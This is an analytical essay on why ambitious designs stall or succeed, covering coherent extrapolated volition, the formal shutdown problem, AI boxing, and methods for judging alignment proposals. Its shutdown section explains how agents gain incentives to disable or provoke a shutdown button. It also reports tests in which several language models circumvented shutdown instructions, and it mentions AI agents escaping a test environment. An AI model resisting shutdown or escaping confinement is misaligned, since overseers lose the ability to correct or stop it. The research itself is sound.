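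Defenders of coherent extrapolated volition value it as a way to avoid writing any one moral theory into an AI. Tarleton's report, also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), argued for building a system to discover what goals people would want after reflection. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it. One commenter there doubted that people would agree even on the procedure. They could still argue over whether to count everyone alive, everyone who has ever lived or future generations, and whether to give rich and powerful people extra weight. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

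Yudkowsky lost confidence in the details almost at once. He wrote in the essay itself that it was "already obsolete", and that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He kept it, but as a more distant goal. The Arbital article recommends it for a project's second advanced AI at the earliest, and in 2022 he wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that it was "far out of reach for our first try". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the organisation he co-founded.)

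In 2023 he added a note to the Arbital article about a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had found. One suggested way to settle disagreements was to let people's extrapolated selves bargain, with a random choice of dictator if the talks failed. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the talks fail, everyone else can expect

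0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore be willing to give the 1% all the world's resources in exchange for not being tortured. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the random dictator. He added that anyone who could miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement the proposal, and that ordinary humans probably shouldn't have tried to anyway.

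### The shutdown problem

If nobody can specify the right goal, an AI should at least let people switch it off and correct it. A simple program is easy to build this way, but an agent that plans ahead to achieve a goal has a reason to resist, because it will usually achieve less of that goal if it is switched off.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI that misbehaves. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first. If the AI didn't care whether it blew up, it wouldn't bother, and the guard could stop it. Armstrong's method ties the explosives to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, and changes the AI's utility in every case where the event happens to

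v = u − U₁ + U₀

where u is the original utility, U₁ is its average if the event happens, and U₀ is its average if the event doesn't happen but everything up to then is the same. The average of v after the event is then U₀, exactly what the AI would expect without it. An AI that values survival at 100 and destruction at 0 gets a bonus of 100 for being destroyed. Armstrong warned that an AI able to rewrite itself might find ways to undermine the arrangement.

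In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied a shutdown button that people choose to press. They called an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and set out five requirements for its utility function. The AI should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, make sure any new agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

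A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't meet these requirements. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, and its programmers will press the button with a probability of one half. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent expects 7. It can guarantee itself 9 by disabling the button, which uses up 1, so it does. If shutting down is worth 16, the agent expects 13, but it can get 16 by making sure that someone presses the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a reward of 10 removes the incentive to interfere, and that figure changes whenever the value the agent expects from normal operation changes.

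Soares and colleagues therefore applied a version of Armstrong's method, which recalculates the reward so that the agent expects the same amount whether or not the button is pressed. This removes the agent's incentive to give up reward to change the chance of a press, but creates a stranger incentive. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails.

- If the agent just watches, it expects 5 when nobody presses the button. Its compensation for a press is also 5.
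- If it builds a small mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent then expects 10 when there is no press, and its compensation for a press rises to 10 as well.

The agent therefore builds the arm and causes its own shutdown whenever its luck is bad. It can also gain by preventing a shutdown. If someone else has built an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent expects 0 in both cases but can raise this to 5 by removing the arm. In practice, the "arm" might be a person who tends to shut the AI down after certain news.

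The method also fails the requirement about new agents. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the button would reduce the value of its normal work from 100 to 99. The agent's compensation for a press would also fall from 100 to 99, so it leaves the feature out, however dangerous the machines would be after a shutdown. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide open". They added that they never expected anyone to install a button like this, and were using it as a small model of correction in general.

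Later papers described the problem more precisely. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a simpler form of indifference can leave an agent with a reason to avoid situations where someone could press the shutdown button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent and proves that the layer works in a large class of simplified worlds. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which utility indifference does work, but they assume away much of the original difficulty. People must stay vigilant, they must always be able to shut down the agent and anything it has built, and the agent must lose nothing by being cautious.

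Another approach is to make shutdown the agent's goal. Goldstein and Robinson argue in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) that such an agent would act as a tripwire, because it would switch itself off if it ever escaped human control. Soares and colleagues had already objected that it might threaten or manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, a risk that Goldstein and Robinson consider less serious.

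The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that an agent meeting six fairly natural conditions will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed whenever it prefers an outcome without a press to one with a press, and will try to cause a press whenever it has the opposite preference. He proposes training agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer life, but still prefer better results within a life of any given length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes tests of this proposal by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others, in which agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to change how long the game lasted. The agents learned to choose almost at random between the possible lengths, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

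Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that chooses between them at random averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent takes the 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Whether it is acceptable depends on how strongly advanced AI will resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the theorems don't settle this. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI that cares what people want might likewise continue working until someone asks it to stop. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorems as predictions, but it doesn't help a designer who can't ensure that the AI cares what people want.

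Experiments on whether language models allow themselves to be shut down have given mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) found a way to continue in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from confusion about conflicting instructions. None of these tests involved serious harm, and passing them doesn't provide the utility function Soares and colleagues were looking for.

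Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, said in *AGI Ruin* that MIRI had "tried and failed" to find a formula for an agent that would let itself be shut down. The word "corrigibility" spread anyway. By 2017 Paul Christiano was using it for a broad disposition to help people notice and fix an AI's mistakes, and many researchers now use it for almost any willingness to accept correction. A company can train a model to be more corrigible in this loose sense and measure some improvement, so someone who hears the word could easily assume that the formal problem has been solved.

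### Where each one stopped

| Design | Where work stopped | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Xanadu | Its teams had no finished product when the web spread | Hypertext, plus two-way links and transclusion within single sites |
| AIXI | No computer can evaluate the formula | Theorems, a definition of intelligence and small approximations |
| Gödel machine | Nobody has axioms that can prove useful changes to a trained model | Agents that rewrite their own code and test the result |
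| Coherent extrapolated volition | Nobody can say how to recognise a correct answer | An ideal to argue about |
| Formal shutdown problem | No known utility function meets all five requirements | Theorems, small trained agents and the word "corrigibility" |

Coherent extrapolated volition comes closest to having stalled. In 22 years, nobody has built it or a working weakened version, and its own author advises against trying. AIXI is better described as partly successful, because theorists have used it for over 20 years without needing to run it. The Gödel machine has also been partly successful since 2025, when a weakened version produced measurable gains. Xanadu is a partial success as a design, since billions of people use hypertext, but the project that was supposed to build it failed. The shutdown problem is unsolved, though researchers were still finding new theorems and training methods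 for it in 2026.

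## What separates the useful designs from the stalled ones?

Eighteen designs, most of them from computing and AI safety, allow a rough test of why some ideas become useful and others don't. The first nine in the table count as useful because people rely on the design or a weaker version of it, or theorists reason with it. The other nine are impossible, unfinished, overtaken or close to stalled.

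"Precise" means that people could tell success from failure. An early instance is a small or restricted example that appeared within about five years. "Problem" refers to whether anyone already had a problem that needed the design when someone first stated it clearly, and "technology" to whether the machines or AI it would use already existed then. A weaker version may have appeared at any time.

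| Design | Outcome | Precise | Early instance | Useful weaker version | Existing problem | Existing technology | Checkable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | Everyday use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | In use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | In use, slow | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
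| Confinement | Weaker versions in use | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Boxed AI | Weaker versions in use | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI tripwire | In company policies | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Oracle machine | Tool of proof | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation | Tool of proof | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AIXI | Tool of theory | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
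| Quantum computer | Small machines | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Gödel machine | Weaker version since 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Oracle AI | Chatbots became agents | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Xanadu | Overtaken by the web | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Formal shutdown problem | Unsolved | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Black-box obfuscation | Impossible in general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
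| Molecular assembler | Close to stalled | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Close to stalled | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hypercomputer | Nobody knows how | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

Many of these answers are judgement calls. Counting only the full "yes" answers gives this:

| Explanation | Useful designs (of 9) | Other designs (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
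| Precise definition | 6 | 5 |
| Early instance | 3 | 2 |
| Useful weaker version | 6 | 3 |
| Existing problem | 4 | 1 |
| Existing technology | 5 | 2 |
| Checkable results | 6 | 4 |

Useful designs do better than stalled ones on each of the six explanations, but never by much. Public-key encryption and black-box obfuscation both get a "yes" on all six, yet people use public-key encryption every day, while a proof shows that black-box obfuscation can't exist for programs in general. So no combination of these explanations can sort all the cases correctly.

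### Six explanations

Precision does not reliably separate the useful designs from the stalled ones. A precise definition seems to have helped zero-knowledge proofs, because researchers could test it on paper long before anyone had a use for it. Coherent extrapolated volition has made almost no progress, and nobody can say how to recognise a correct answer from it. But AIXI was completely precise and nobody can build it, the shutdown problem has five exact requirements and no solution, and AI developers widely adopted boxing although its definition was vague.

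Precise definitions did help researchers learn sooner whether a design was possible, even when it wasn't. Cryptographers had the idea of a general obfuscator for 25 years before anyone defined it. The paper that defined it also proved it impossible, and without a definition they might still be trying to build one.

An early working example is a weaker sign that a design will become useful than one might expect. Zero-knowledge proofs and public-key encryption both had early examples. Homomorphic encryption had one too, since RSA could already multiply encrypted numbers in 1978, but the full design took another 31 years. Black-box obfuscation works for simple programs that only check a password. The oracle machine was useful without ever having an interesting example. An example proves that something meets the definition, which is worth knowing, but it may be weak evidence about harder members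 of the same class.

Much of the practical success came from weaker versions of the designs. Sandboxes leave some channels open, company thresholds usually don't shut anything down, and encryption that could only add numbers was good enough for counting votes. Xanadu fits this explanation less well. The web was a weaker version of Nelson's hypertext and enormously valuable, but other people built it, and it took the users Xanadu would have needed. The explanation is also partly circular, since confinement, boxed AI and tripwires count as useful because people use weaker versions of them.

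Public-key encryption became useful partly because armies and banks already needed to deliver keys. But zero-knowledge proofs had little practical use for decades, and nobody knew of an important problem for a quantum computer to solve until nine years after Deutsch defined the machine. Perhaps a problem just has to turn up eventually, as digital money did for zero-knowledge proofs and capable AI did for AI boxes. That explanation fits the cases better, but it is hard to test because it has no deadline, and someone may still need an unused design such as coherent extrapolated volition in 2060.

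Designs that could run on existing machines did better than those that couldn't, and public-key encryption is again the best example. The oracle machine is the clearest exception, since it became useful even though it depends on a component that no known physics can supply. The Gödel machine needs no unusual hardware, but it stalled because nobody has the axioms it would need.

The remaining explanation, that useful designs had a community able to check results, fits only some of the cases. Cryptographers break each other's schemes and publish the attacks. But boxing spread even though the players in the AI-box games kept their winning arguments secret, and the shutdown problem is still unsolved after a decade of theorems that anyone can check.

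Checkable designs may have done better only because many of them are cryptographic. All five cryptographic designs in the table have checkable results and use existing technology, and four of the five are useful. Without them, two of the five remaining useful designs (40%) have checkable results, compared with three of the other eight (38%). The gap for existing technology also mostly disappears. Other features of cryptography could explain its success, such as adversaries who are easy to describe and programs that people write line by line.

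### Useful in different ways

This question is hard to answer partly because designs can be useful in different ways. The oracle machine, indistinguishability obfuscation and AIXI are useful in theory. All three are precise and have results that can be checked, though none had an early working example. Boxed AI and tripwires are useful in practice, even though they were vague and concerned AI that did not exist. They succeeded when developers needed some protection and could accept something less than the original idea.

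This suggests a looser rule. Every useful design in the table either was precise and had checkable results, or had a useful weaker version. Oracle AI, the molecular assembler, coherent extrapolated volition and the hypercomputer met neither condition, and none of them is among the useful designs.

Five of the less successful designs also pass, so passing does not guarantee that a design will become useful. The rule also naturally fits the table, because it was found by looking at the table. Anthropic capture, which is not in the table, fits too, since it had no precise test and no usable weaker version, and no AI company adopted it. But it is only one more case from the same literature, so it is weak confirmation.

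### What philosophers and sociologists would look at

The philosopher Imre Lakatos would have judged these designs by what their supporters did after a setback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his theory as a radical revision of Karl Popper's way of separating science from non-science. Popper stressed that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Lakatos thought scientists reasonably protect their central ideas from refutation by changing the assumptions around them. But in *Science as Successful Prediction* he accepts a new theory "only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts". A research programme is *progressive* if its changes predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and *degenerating* if they only explain away failures.

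By this test, research on boxing did well when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, much as Babcock and colleagues had predicted ten years earlier. Coherent extrapolated volition looks degenerating, because its defenders can blame any failure on the method of extrapolation without making a new prediction. The test is harder to apply to an oracle machine, which makes no predictions about nature, unless new theorems count as novel facts.

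Larry Laudan, an American philosopher, distinguished what to believe from what to work on. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he argued that scientists should *accept* the approach that has solved the most important problems, but may reasonably *pursue* one that has solved fewer if it is currently solving them faster. Quantum computing in 1996 shows why this distinction is useful. No useful machine existed, and many physicists doubted that one ever would. But over the previous two years, researchers had found a way to factor large numbers and a way to correct errors. This progress justified working on quantum computers, even though it gave little reason to expect one soon.

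Recent progress can also mislead. Indistinguishability obfuscation had no plausible construction for its first 12 years, so by Laudan's measure it would probably have ranked low in 2012 and near the top a year later.

Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, applies a more forgiving standard to AI alignment. Shimi wouldn't bet on any alignment proposal of the time, yet thinks the field is making progress, because discoveries usually come from ideas that were wrong in a helpful way. For example, Copernicus's system at first predicted the planets no better than Ptolemy's. The phrase "productive mistakes" comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired his friend Yutaka Taniyama for making many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Andrew Wiles later proved Fermat's Last Theorem by way of a conjecture the two had formulated.

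Black-box obfuscation is a good example of a productive mistake, since the proof that it was impossible came with the definition that replaced it. Such mistakes are hard to recognise in advance. Shimi admits that most odd ideas will be garbage, and credits one proposal for the discussion it generated while disagreeing with its constraints and every suggested solution. But discussion is a weak test of usefulness, since coherent extrapolated volition has generated it for 22 years.

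The short essay *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* sets a stricter test for an approach, which is whether it is likely to lead to better approaches as well as whether people can make progress with it now. The essay recounts a conversation in which a researcher guesses that the right paradigm for alignment is perhaps three paradigms away. A commenter replies that groups rarely agree on theories but do notice when someone solves a problem, whatever they thought of that person's ideas. On that view, producing new approaches isn't enough unless one of them eventually makes something work.

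Sociologists of expectations give much less weight to whether an idea is good. Since the 1990s, Harro van Lente and others have studied how promises about a technology attract money and staff, which can help make the promises come true. Moore's law is a standard example. It began in 1965 as an observation about how many components fit on a chip. Chip makers later treated it as a target and planned their investments around it, because a company that fell behind expected to lose to its competitors.

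These accounts disagree about particular cases. Around 1990, Xanadu had a vivid promise and a corporate sponsor, while zero-knowledge proofs had a series of strong theorems but hardly any customers. Someone judging by funding would have picked Xanadu, but Laudan's account would have favored zero-knowledge proofs, which were the better choice. In 2020, researchers had few results on tripwires, so Lakatos and Laudan would have given the idea little credit, yet within four years 16 companies had promised to set thresholds. A sociologist of expectations would have been less surprised, since a public promise by one company puts pressure on the others.

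Money and promises seem to explain why designs are adopted better than they explain how designs are discovered. No amount of enthusiasm could have made black-box obfuscation work, because a proof showed it was impossible.

### How weak is the comparison?

The three largest gaps in the count are only three designs each. If the "yes" answers were assigned at random, each of those three explanations would have about a one-in-six chance of showing a gap of three or more in favour of the useful designs. With six explanations to try, at least one such gap is more likely than not to appear by chance.

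The results depend on the definition of "useful", so someone who wanted to praise theory or practice could choose a definition that gave the answer they preferred. If "useful" requires practical use, the oracle machine, indistinguishability obfuscation and AIXI no longer qualify. Three of the six remaining useful designs are then precise, compared with eight of the other 12, so precision looks like a slight disadvantage. All six useful designs have a weaker version, compared with three of the other 12.

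A more serious problem is that hardly anyone remembers designs that a few people discussed and then dropped. People remember zero-knowledge proofs for their success and Xanadu for its conspicuous failure. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 designs, 900 precise and 100 vague, and 1% of each group becomes useful. Nine of the ten successes will be precise, even though precision made no difference. To find that out, one has to check how many of the 990 failures were also precise.

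Research on commercial products has the same gap. Academic studies of failed products are much less common than studies of successful ones. When the US statistics agency NCSES and the research institute SRI wrote case studies of innovations that failed after reaching the market, they had to rely mainly on press reports.

Hindsight also affects the answers themselves. The 1985 definition of zero-knowledge seems precise now that textbooks contain a cleaned-up version, but the conference reviewers who rejected its earlier drafts found it less clear. If Xanadu had beaten the web, people might now describe its 17 aims as a model specification.

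### Two studies of where inventions came from

In the 1960s, two US government agencies tried, on a larger scale, to trace the research behind successful technologies. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, began with 20 weapon systems and pieces of military equipment, including missiles, a cargo aircraft and a night-vision scope. Teams looked for science and technology that earlier equipment had not used, then traced each advance back to the people responsible. They documented 710 "events", each a new idea and the work of testing it.

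Few of the events came from basic research. Of the 686 with enough data, 9% fell into the Defense Department's "research" category, and almost all the rest were some form of development. A 1967 account of the project in *Science* put the share from undirected science, done only to add to knowledge, at 0.3%.

The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) reached the opposite conclusion. It covered five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique). About 70% of the events it traced were "non-mission" research, which people did to gain knowledge rather than for a particular application.

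The usual explanation is that the studies covered different periods. Project Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War, a period of about 20 years, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s.

| Years before the innovation | Non-mission events already finished | Mission-oriented events already finished |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

A 20-year window would therefore have missed 70% of the non-mission research in TRACES, but this accounts for only part of the disagreement with Hindsight. If 70 of 100 events were non-mission and the other 30 followed the mission-oriented pattern, the window would keep 21 non-mission events and about 19 others. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to about 53%, still far above anything in Hindsight.

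Other differences must explain the rest. The TRACES teams had more freedom in classifying events and stopped counting when each innovation appeared. Hindsight kept counting through the development of each weapon, and 41% of the events behind the LANCE missile and 60% of those behind the MINUTEMAN II came after development had started. Hindsight also gave each event equal weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a small improvement to a radar. And each agency got a result that suited it. The Defense Department wanted to show that directed research was worthwhile, and the National Science Foundation funds undirected research.

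Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed Hindsight, wrote that the study could not support conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research, because many of the important events came before the period it covered. It also examined only successes and had no control group. He doubted a study of failures would be easy, citing the NAVAHO missile, which never became operational but produced a great deal of useful technology. Xanadu and black-box obfuscation are hard to classify for the same reason.

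Hindsight offers some support for the idea that designs need an existing problem. In more than 85% of its technological events, a group working on an application had already defined the problem. But a high figure is to be expected from a study that starts with finished weapons, because armed forces order weapons to meet a need. TRACES found that all five of its cases started from non-mission research, which is compatible with Hindsight's finding. Public-key encryption, for example, began with the practical problem of delivering keys, and its inventors solved it with number theory that mathematicians had developed for other reasons.

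Hindsight makes existing technology look less important. The military began developing three of the systems, including LANCE, after being assured that the necessary science and technology already existed. The timing of the events shows that these assurances were wrong, but engineers filled the gaps and built the systems anyway. They were improving on earlier missiles and aircraft, which is easier than inventing a new kind of machine, but these cases suggest that people often misjudge what a design still lacks.

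An expert community can be good at checking finished results and still be poor at judging which ideas deserve a chance. Some of the most important scientific work in Hindsight came from people whose peers knew about their approach and disagreed with it. They left and found money elsewhere, and in at least four cases their idea became a dominant technology. The repeated rejections of the zero-knowledge paper also suggest this weakness in judging new ideas.

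### Papers that slept for decades

Turing's oracle attracted almost no interest for five years, which may encourage anyone whose own idea is getting none. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied how often scientific papers go unnoticed for a long time and then become popular. They gave each of 22 million papers a score,

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

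where cₜ is the number of citations the paper received in year t, and ℓₜ is the number it would have received if its citations had risen in a straight line to their peak. The sum runs from publication to the peak year. A paper with no citations until year 5, when it gets 10, falls short of the line by 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the years between, so its score is 20. If the same peak comes in year 50, the score is 245. A paper whose citations climb steadily scores 0.

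The highest score for delayed recognition, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper on how substances in solution stick to surfaces. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002, as did those of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, now the basis of a standard statistical method. Ke and colleagues found no sharp boundary between such papers and ordinary ones, and concluded that delayed recognition is far from exceptional.

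They also found that for about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. This suggests a cause, since often researchers in another field had discovered that they needed an old result. *Kissed by a prince* (Physics Today, 2015) reports that some physics papers lay dormant until a better experimental technique revived them. Both patterns appear among the designs. Blockchains gave zero-knowledge proofs their first large market, and progress in AI made boxes and tripwires relevant.

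These findings give little reason to be patient with a particular neglected idea. Ke and colleagues left out uncited papers, which made up more than a third of the 35 million in their main database. Co-author Filippo Radicchi told Nature (2015) that a paper with no citations after ten years will probably never get any.

Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, counted about 4.3 million medical papers that received at most one citation a year in their first five years. Roughly one in 1,000 then averaged at least five a year for the next five. Among papers from around 2000, doubling the initial period of low citation cut the number that were later recognized by a factor of about eight. For papers from the early 1980s, the factor was closer to three. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* cites an earlier estimate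 of 1.3 in 10,000, based on a different definition.

Citations measure attention, and a design can get plenty of attention without progress. So these odds apply to an obscure proposal that nobody has taken up, but not to a famous one that nobody can build.

### Which explanations survive

The best-supported explanation for why some designs came into practical use is that they had a weaker version people wanted. This holds for all six designs in use, though partly because of how "useful" is defined, and it helps explain why vague ideas such as boxing could spread. The evidence for it is moderate. It doesn't extend to theory, where the oracle machine succeeded without a weaker version.

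Whether a problem needs the design also matters, but that problem can arise decades later and in another field. The studies of citations and of weapons both suggest this, though both are flawed because they start from successes. The lack of such a problem so far is weak evidence against a design.

Precision and checkable results probably belong together. They do little to predict whether anyone will build a design, and the apparent benefit of checking may come from working in cryptography. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that they help people find out sooner whether an idea is wrong and make it possible to reason with a design that nobody can build. Every design in the table that is useful mainly in theory was precise and had checkable results.

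Existing technology affects how long a design takes more clearly than whether it succeeds. Having an early example is the weakest of the six explanations for why some designs became useful and others stalled. An early example shows that the definition can be met, but three decades of work may still remain, as with homomorphic encryption.

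## How should a new proposal be judged before the field agrees on methods?

Scientists usually test an idea against the world, and engineers build a version, watch it fail and improve it. Neither method works directly on a plan for keeping a superintelligent AI safe, because nobody has such an AI to try it on. Shimi, who defended productive mistakes in alignment, compares this to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Doctors could study similar diseases, but they would have no patients or samples.

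Researchers can test a proposed method on today's AI models, but they disagree about how much that reveals. Optimists expect a method that works on current models to keep working on stronger ones, while pessimists expect it to fail once a model can deceive its testers. Both groups expect the method to work on current models, so success there can't settle the dispute.

### Learning about absent systems

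Theoretical computer scientists often learn about things they can't observe, and Shimi sees parallels to their methods in alignment research.

One method is to show that something holds for most members of a class. Bostrom argued that most goals give an AI a reason to protect itself and gather resources. Alex Turner and colleagues later proved results of this kind for simplified worlds. For example, suppose going left leads to one outcome and going right leads to a choice of three. If each of the four is equally likely to be an AI's favourite, the AI has a three in four chance of going right, because that keeps more options open. But developers don't pick goals at random, and the goals they pick may be among the exceptions.

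Researchers can also compare the difficulty of two problems. A proposal that can't solve an easier problem can't solve a harder version of it, just as someone who can't run 5 kilometres can't run a marathon. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that people who push hard on a measure of what they want often lose the thing itself, as when a school raises its test scores by teaching only the test. Some people object that human values change, so there is no fixed thing to lose. But the problem remains if changing values are at least as hard to aim for as fixed ones, which is disputed.

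A third method is to rule out a whole type of argument, as the 1975 oracle results did for P versus NP. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If the thesis is right, any argument that AI will be kind simply because it is intelligent is missing a step, though the thesis doesn't show that AI will be unkind.

These methods are more useful for understanding why the problem is hard than for judging whether a particular solution works. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Some work can be checked with a number, such as how well a model predicts text. In ordinary science, people interpret experiments and check proofs, and experts often agree eventually. In *conceptual* research, which includes philosophy and overall safety strategies,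 people can only think and argue. Carlsmith considers humanity's record of judging such work fairly weak, because disagreements are widespread and long-lasting.

Work can move from one category to another. Carlsmith lists the 2018 proposal for AI debate as conceptual, but in 2024 Khan and colleagues tested debate with human judges. Someone deciding in 2018 whether to fund the proposal had to rely on the theory and a small experiment with handwritten digits, because the better test didn't exist yet.

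People who can't judge a piece of work directly can look at how it was produced. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still find out whether respected physicists wrote it. This helps less in alignment, where experts disagree about whose work is good. It may help even less with proposals written by AI, because readers may have little evidence that the AI was trying to be right rather than just to please them.

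### Seven steps

The following procedure relies on reputation as little as possible. For each step, one past case shows why it is useful and another shows how it can mislead.

1. *State what would count as failure.* Once cryptographers had defined a general obfuscator exactly, they could prove it impossible. But AI boxing would have done badly at this step, since its definition was vague, and developers now depend on versions of it.
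2. *Find the smallest partial instance.* The first paper on zero-knowledge proofs included a working protocol for squares, so readers could see that something met its strange definition. An instance can also raise false hopes, since homomorphic encryption had one decades before the full design.
3. *List the missing ingredients and who is working on them.* In 2003, the list for the Gödel machine would have included axioms that could prove a rewrite useful, and nobody was close to having them. A list for zero-knowledge proofs in 1990 would have left out the developers of digital currencies, who later paid for much of the work on faster proofs.
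4. *Ask which weakened version would still help.* Lampson did this for confinement when he suggested slowing a leak that nobody could stop. Xanadu would have passed easily, but other people built the simpler version.
5. *Try to prove the design impossible.* The proof that fair poker by telephone is impossible applied only to players with unlimited computing time, which left room for a method that worked. A hasty reviewer in 1994 might have used this step to dismiss quantum computers, because a theorem forbids copying an unknown quantum state and error correction seemed to need copies.
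6. *Ask what the work yields if nobody ever builds the design.* Turing's oracle gave theorists a way to compare unsolvable problems. Clarke's relay satellites would have scored poorly, since a plan for satellites isn't much use without satellites.
7. *Set a date for review.* A ten-year review of coherent extrapolated volition, in 2014, would have found no working version of any kind. But a ten-year review of indistinguishability obfuscation, in 2011, might have ended work on it two years before the first candidate appeared.

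The definition comes first because without one, nobody can find an instance of the design or prove it impossible. A proposal doesn't have to do well at every step. Turing's oracle was worth studying even though it would have failed steps 2 and 4.

The procedure's steps come from these cases, so the cases can't show that it works. In a fairer test, several people would apply it to new proposals, write down their judgements and compare them with the results ten years later.

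### What a 17% chance can justify

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the answers might affect a funding decision. Suppose that 5 out of 100 proposals of some kind will eventually succeed, and that partial instances turn up for 80% of the proposals that will succeed and 20% of those that won't. Then 4 successes and 19 failures will have a partial instance, so a proposal that has one has a 4 in 23 chance of success, or about 17%.

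Suppose fully developing the design costs £20 million and success is worth £100 million. With a 17.4% chance of success, the expected return is £17.4 million, so full development loses £2.6 million on average.

A £500,000 grant for a second test can still be a good idea. If the second test is as informative as the first and independent of it, the design has a 30% chance of passing. A pass raises the chance of success to 46%, and full development then gains almost £26 million on average. If the design fails, its chance of success falls back to 5% and the funder stops. The grant is therefore worth about £7.3 million on average, after its cost.

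The same grant would have been wasted if it had been made before anyone found the partial instance, because a pass would only have raised the chance of success from 5% to 17%. That isn't enough to justify the full project.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which is hard to estimate because nobody has a complete list of failed proposals. If only 1 in 100 proposals succeeds, the same evidence raises the chance of success to about 4%. The second test also has to differ enough from the first, because another toy example from the same team may add very little.

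Funders of AI safety work have to compare proposals even when success could be worth far more than the cost, and small tests are a cheap way to do that. If preventing a catastrophe is worth £1 trillion, a 0.01% chance of preventing it is worth £100 million, which seems to justify spending £20 million on a proposal. But the same is true of thousands of other proposals, and funders can't pay for them all.

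### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a design class that makes a good trial for the procedure. A guaranteed safe AI comes with a numerical guarantee about its behaviour, which needs three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
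- a *verifier*, which shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, and gives evidence that others can check.

A hypothetical AI controls a 100-litre water tank. Once a minute it checks the level and, if there are more than 80 litres, lets out 10. The specification is that the tank never overflows. Recorded inflow has never exceeded 5 litres a minute, but the world model includes inflows of up to 10, as a precaution. If the level starts at 80 or below, it can never go above 90, because each check leaves at most 80 litres in the tank and at most 10 more arrive before the next one.

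This proof covers every pattern of inflow up to 10 litres a minute, while tests could try only some of them. But if a storm brings 30 litres in a minute, the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful AI. They cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

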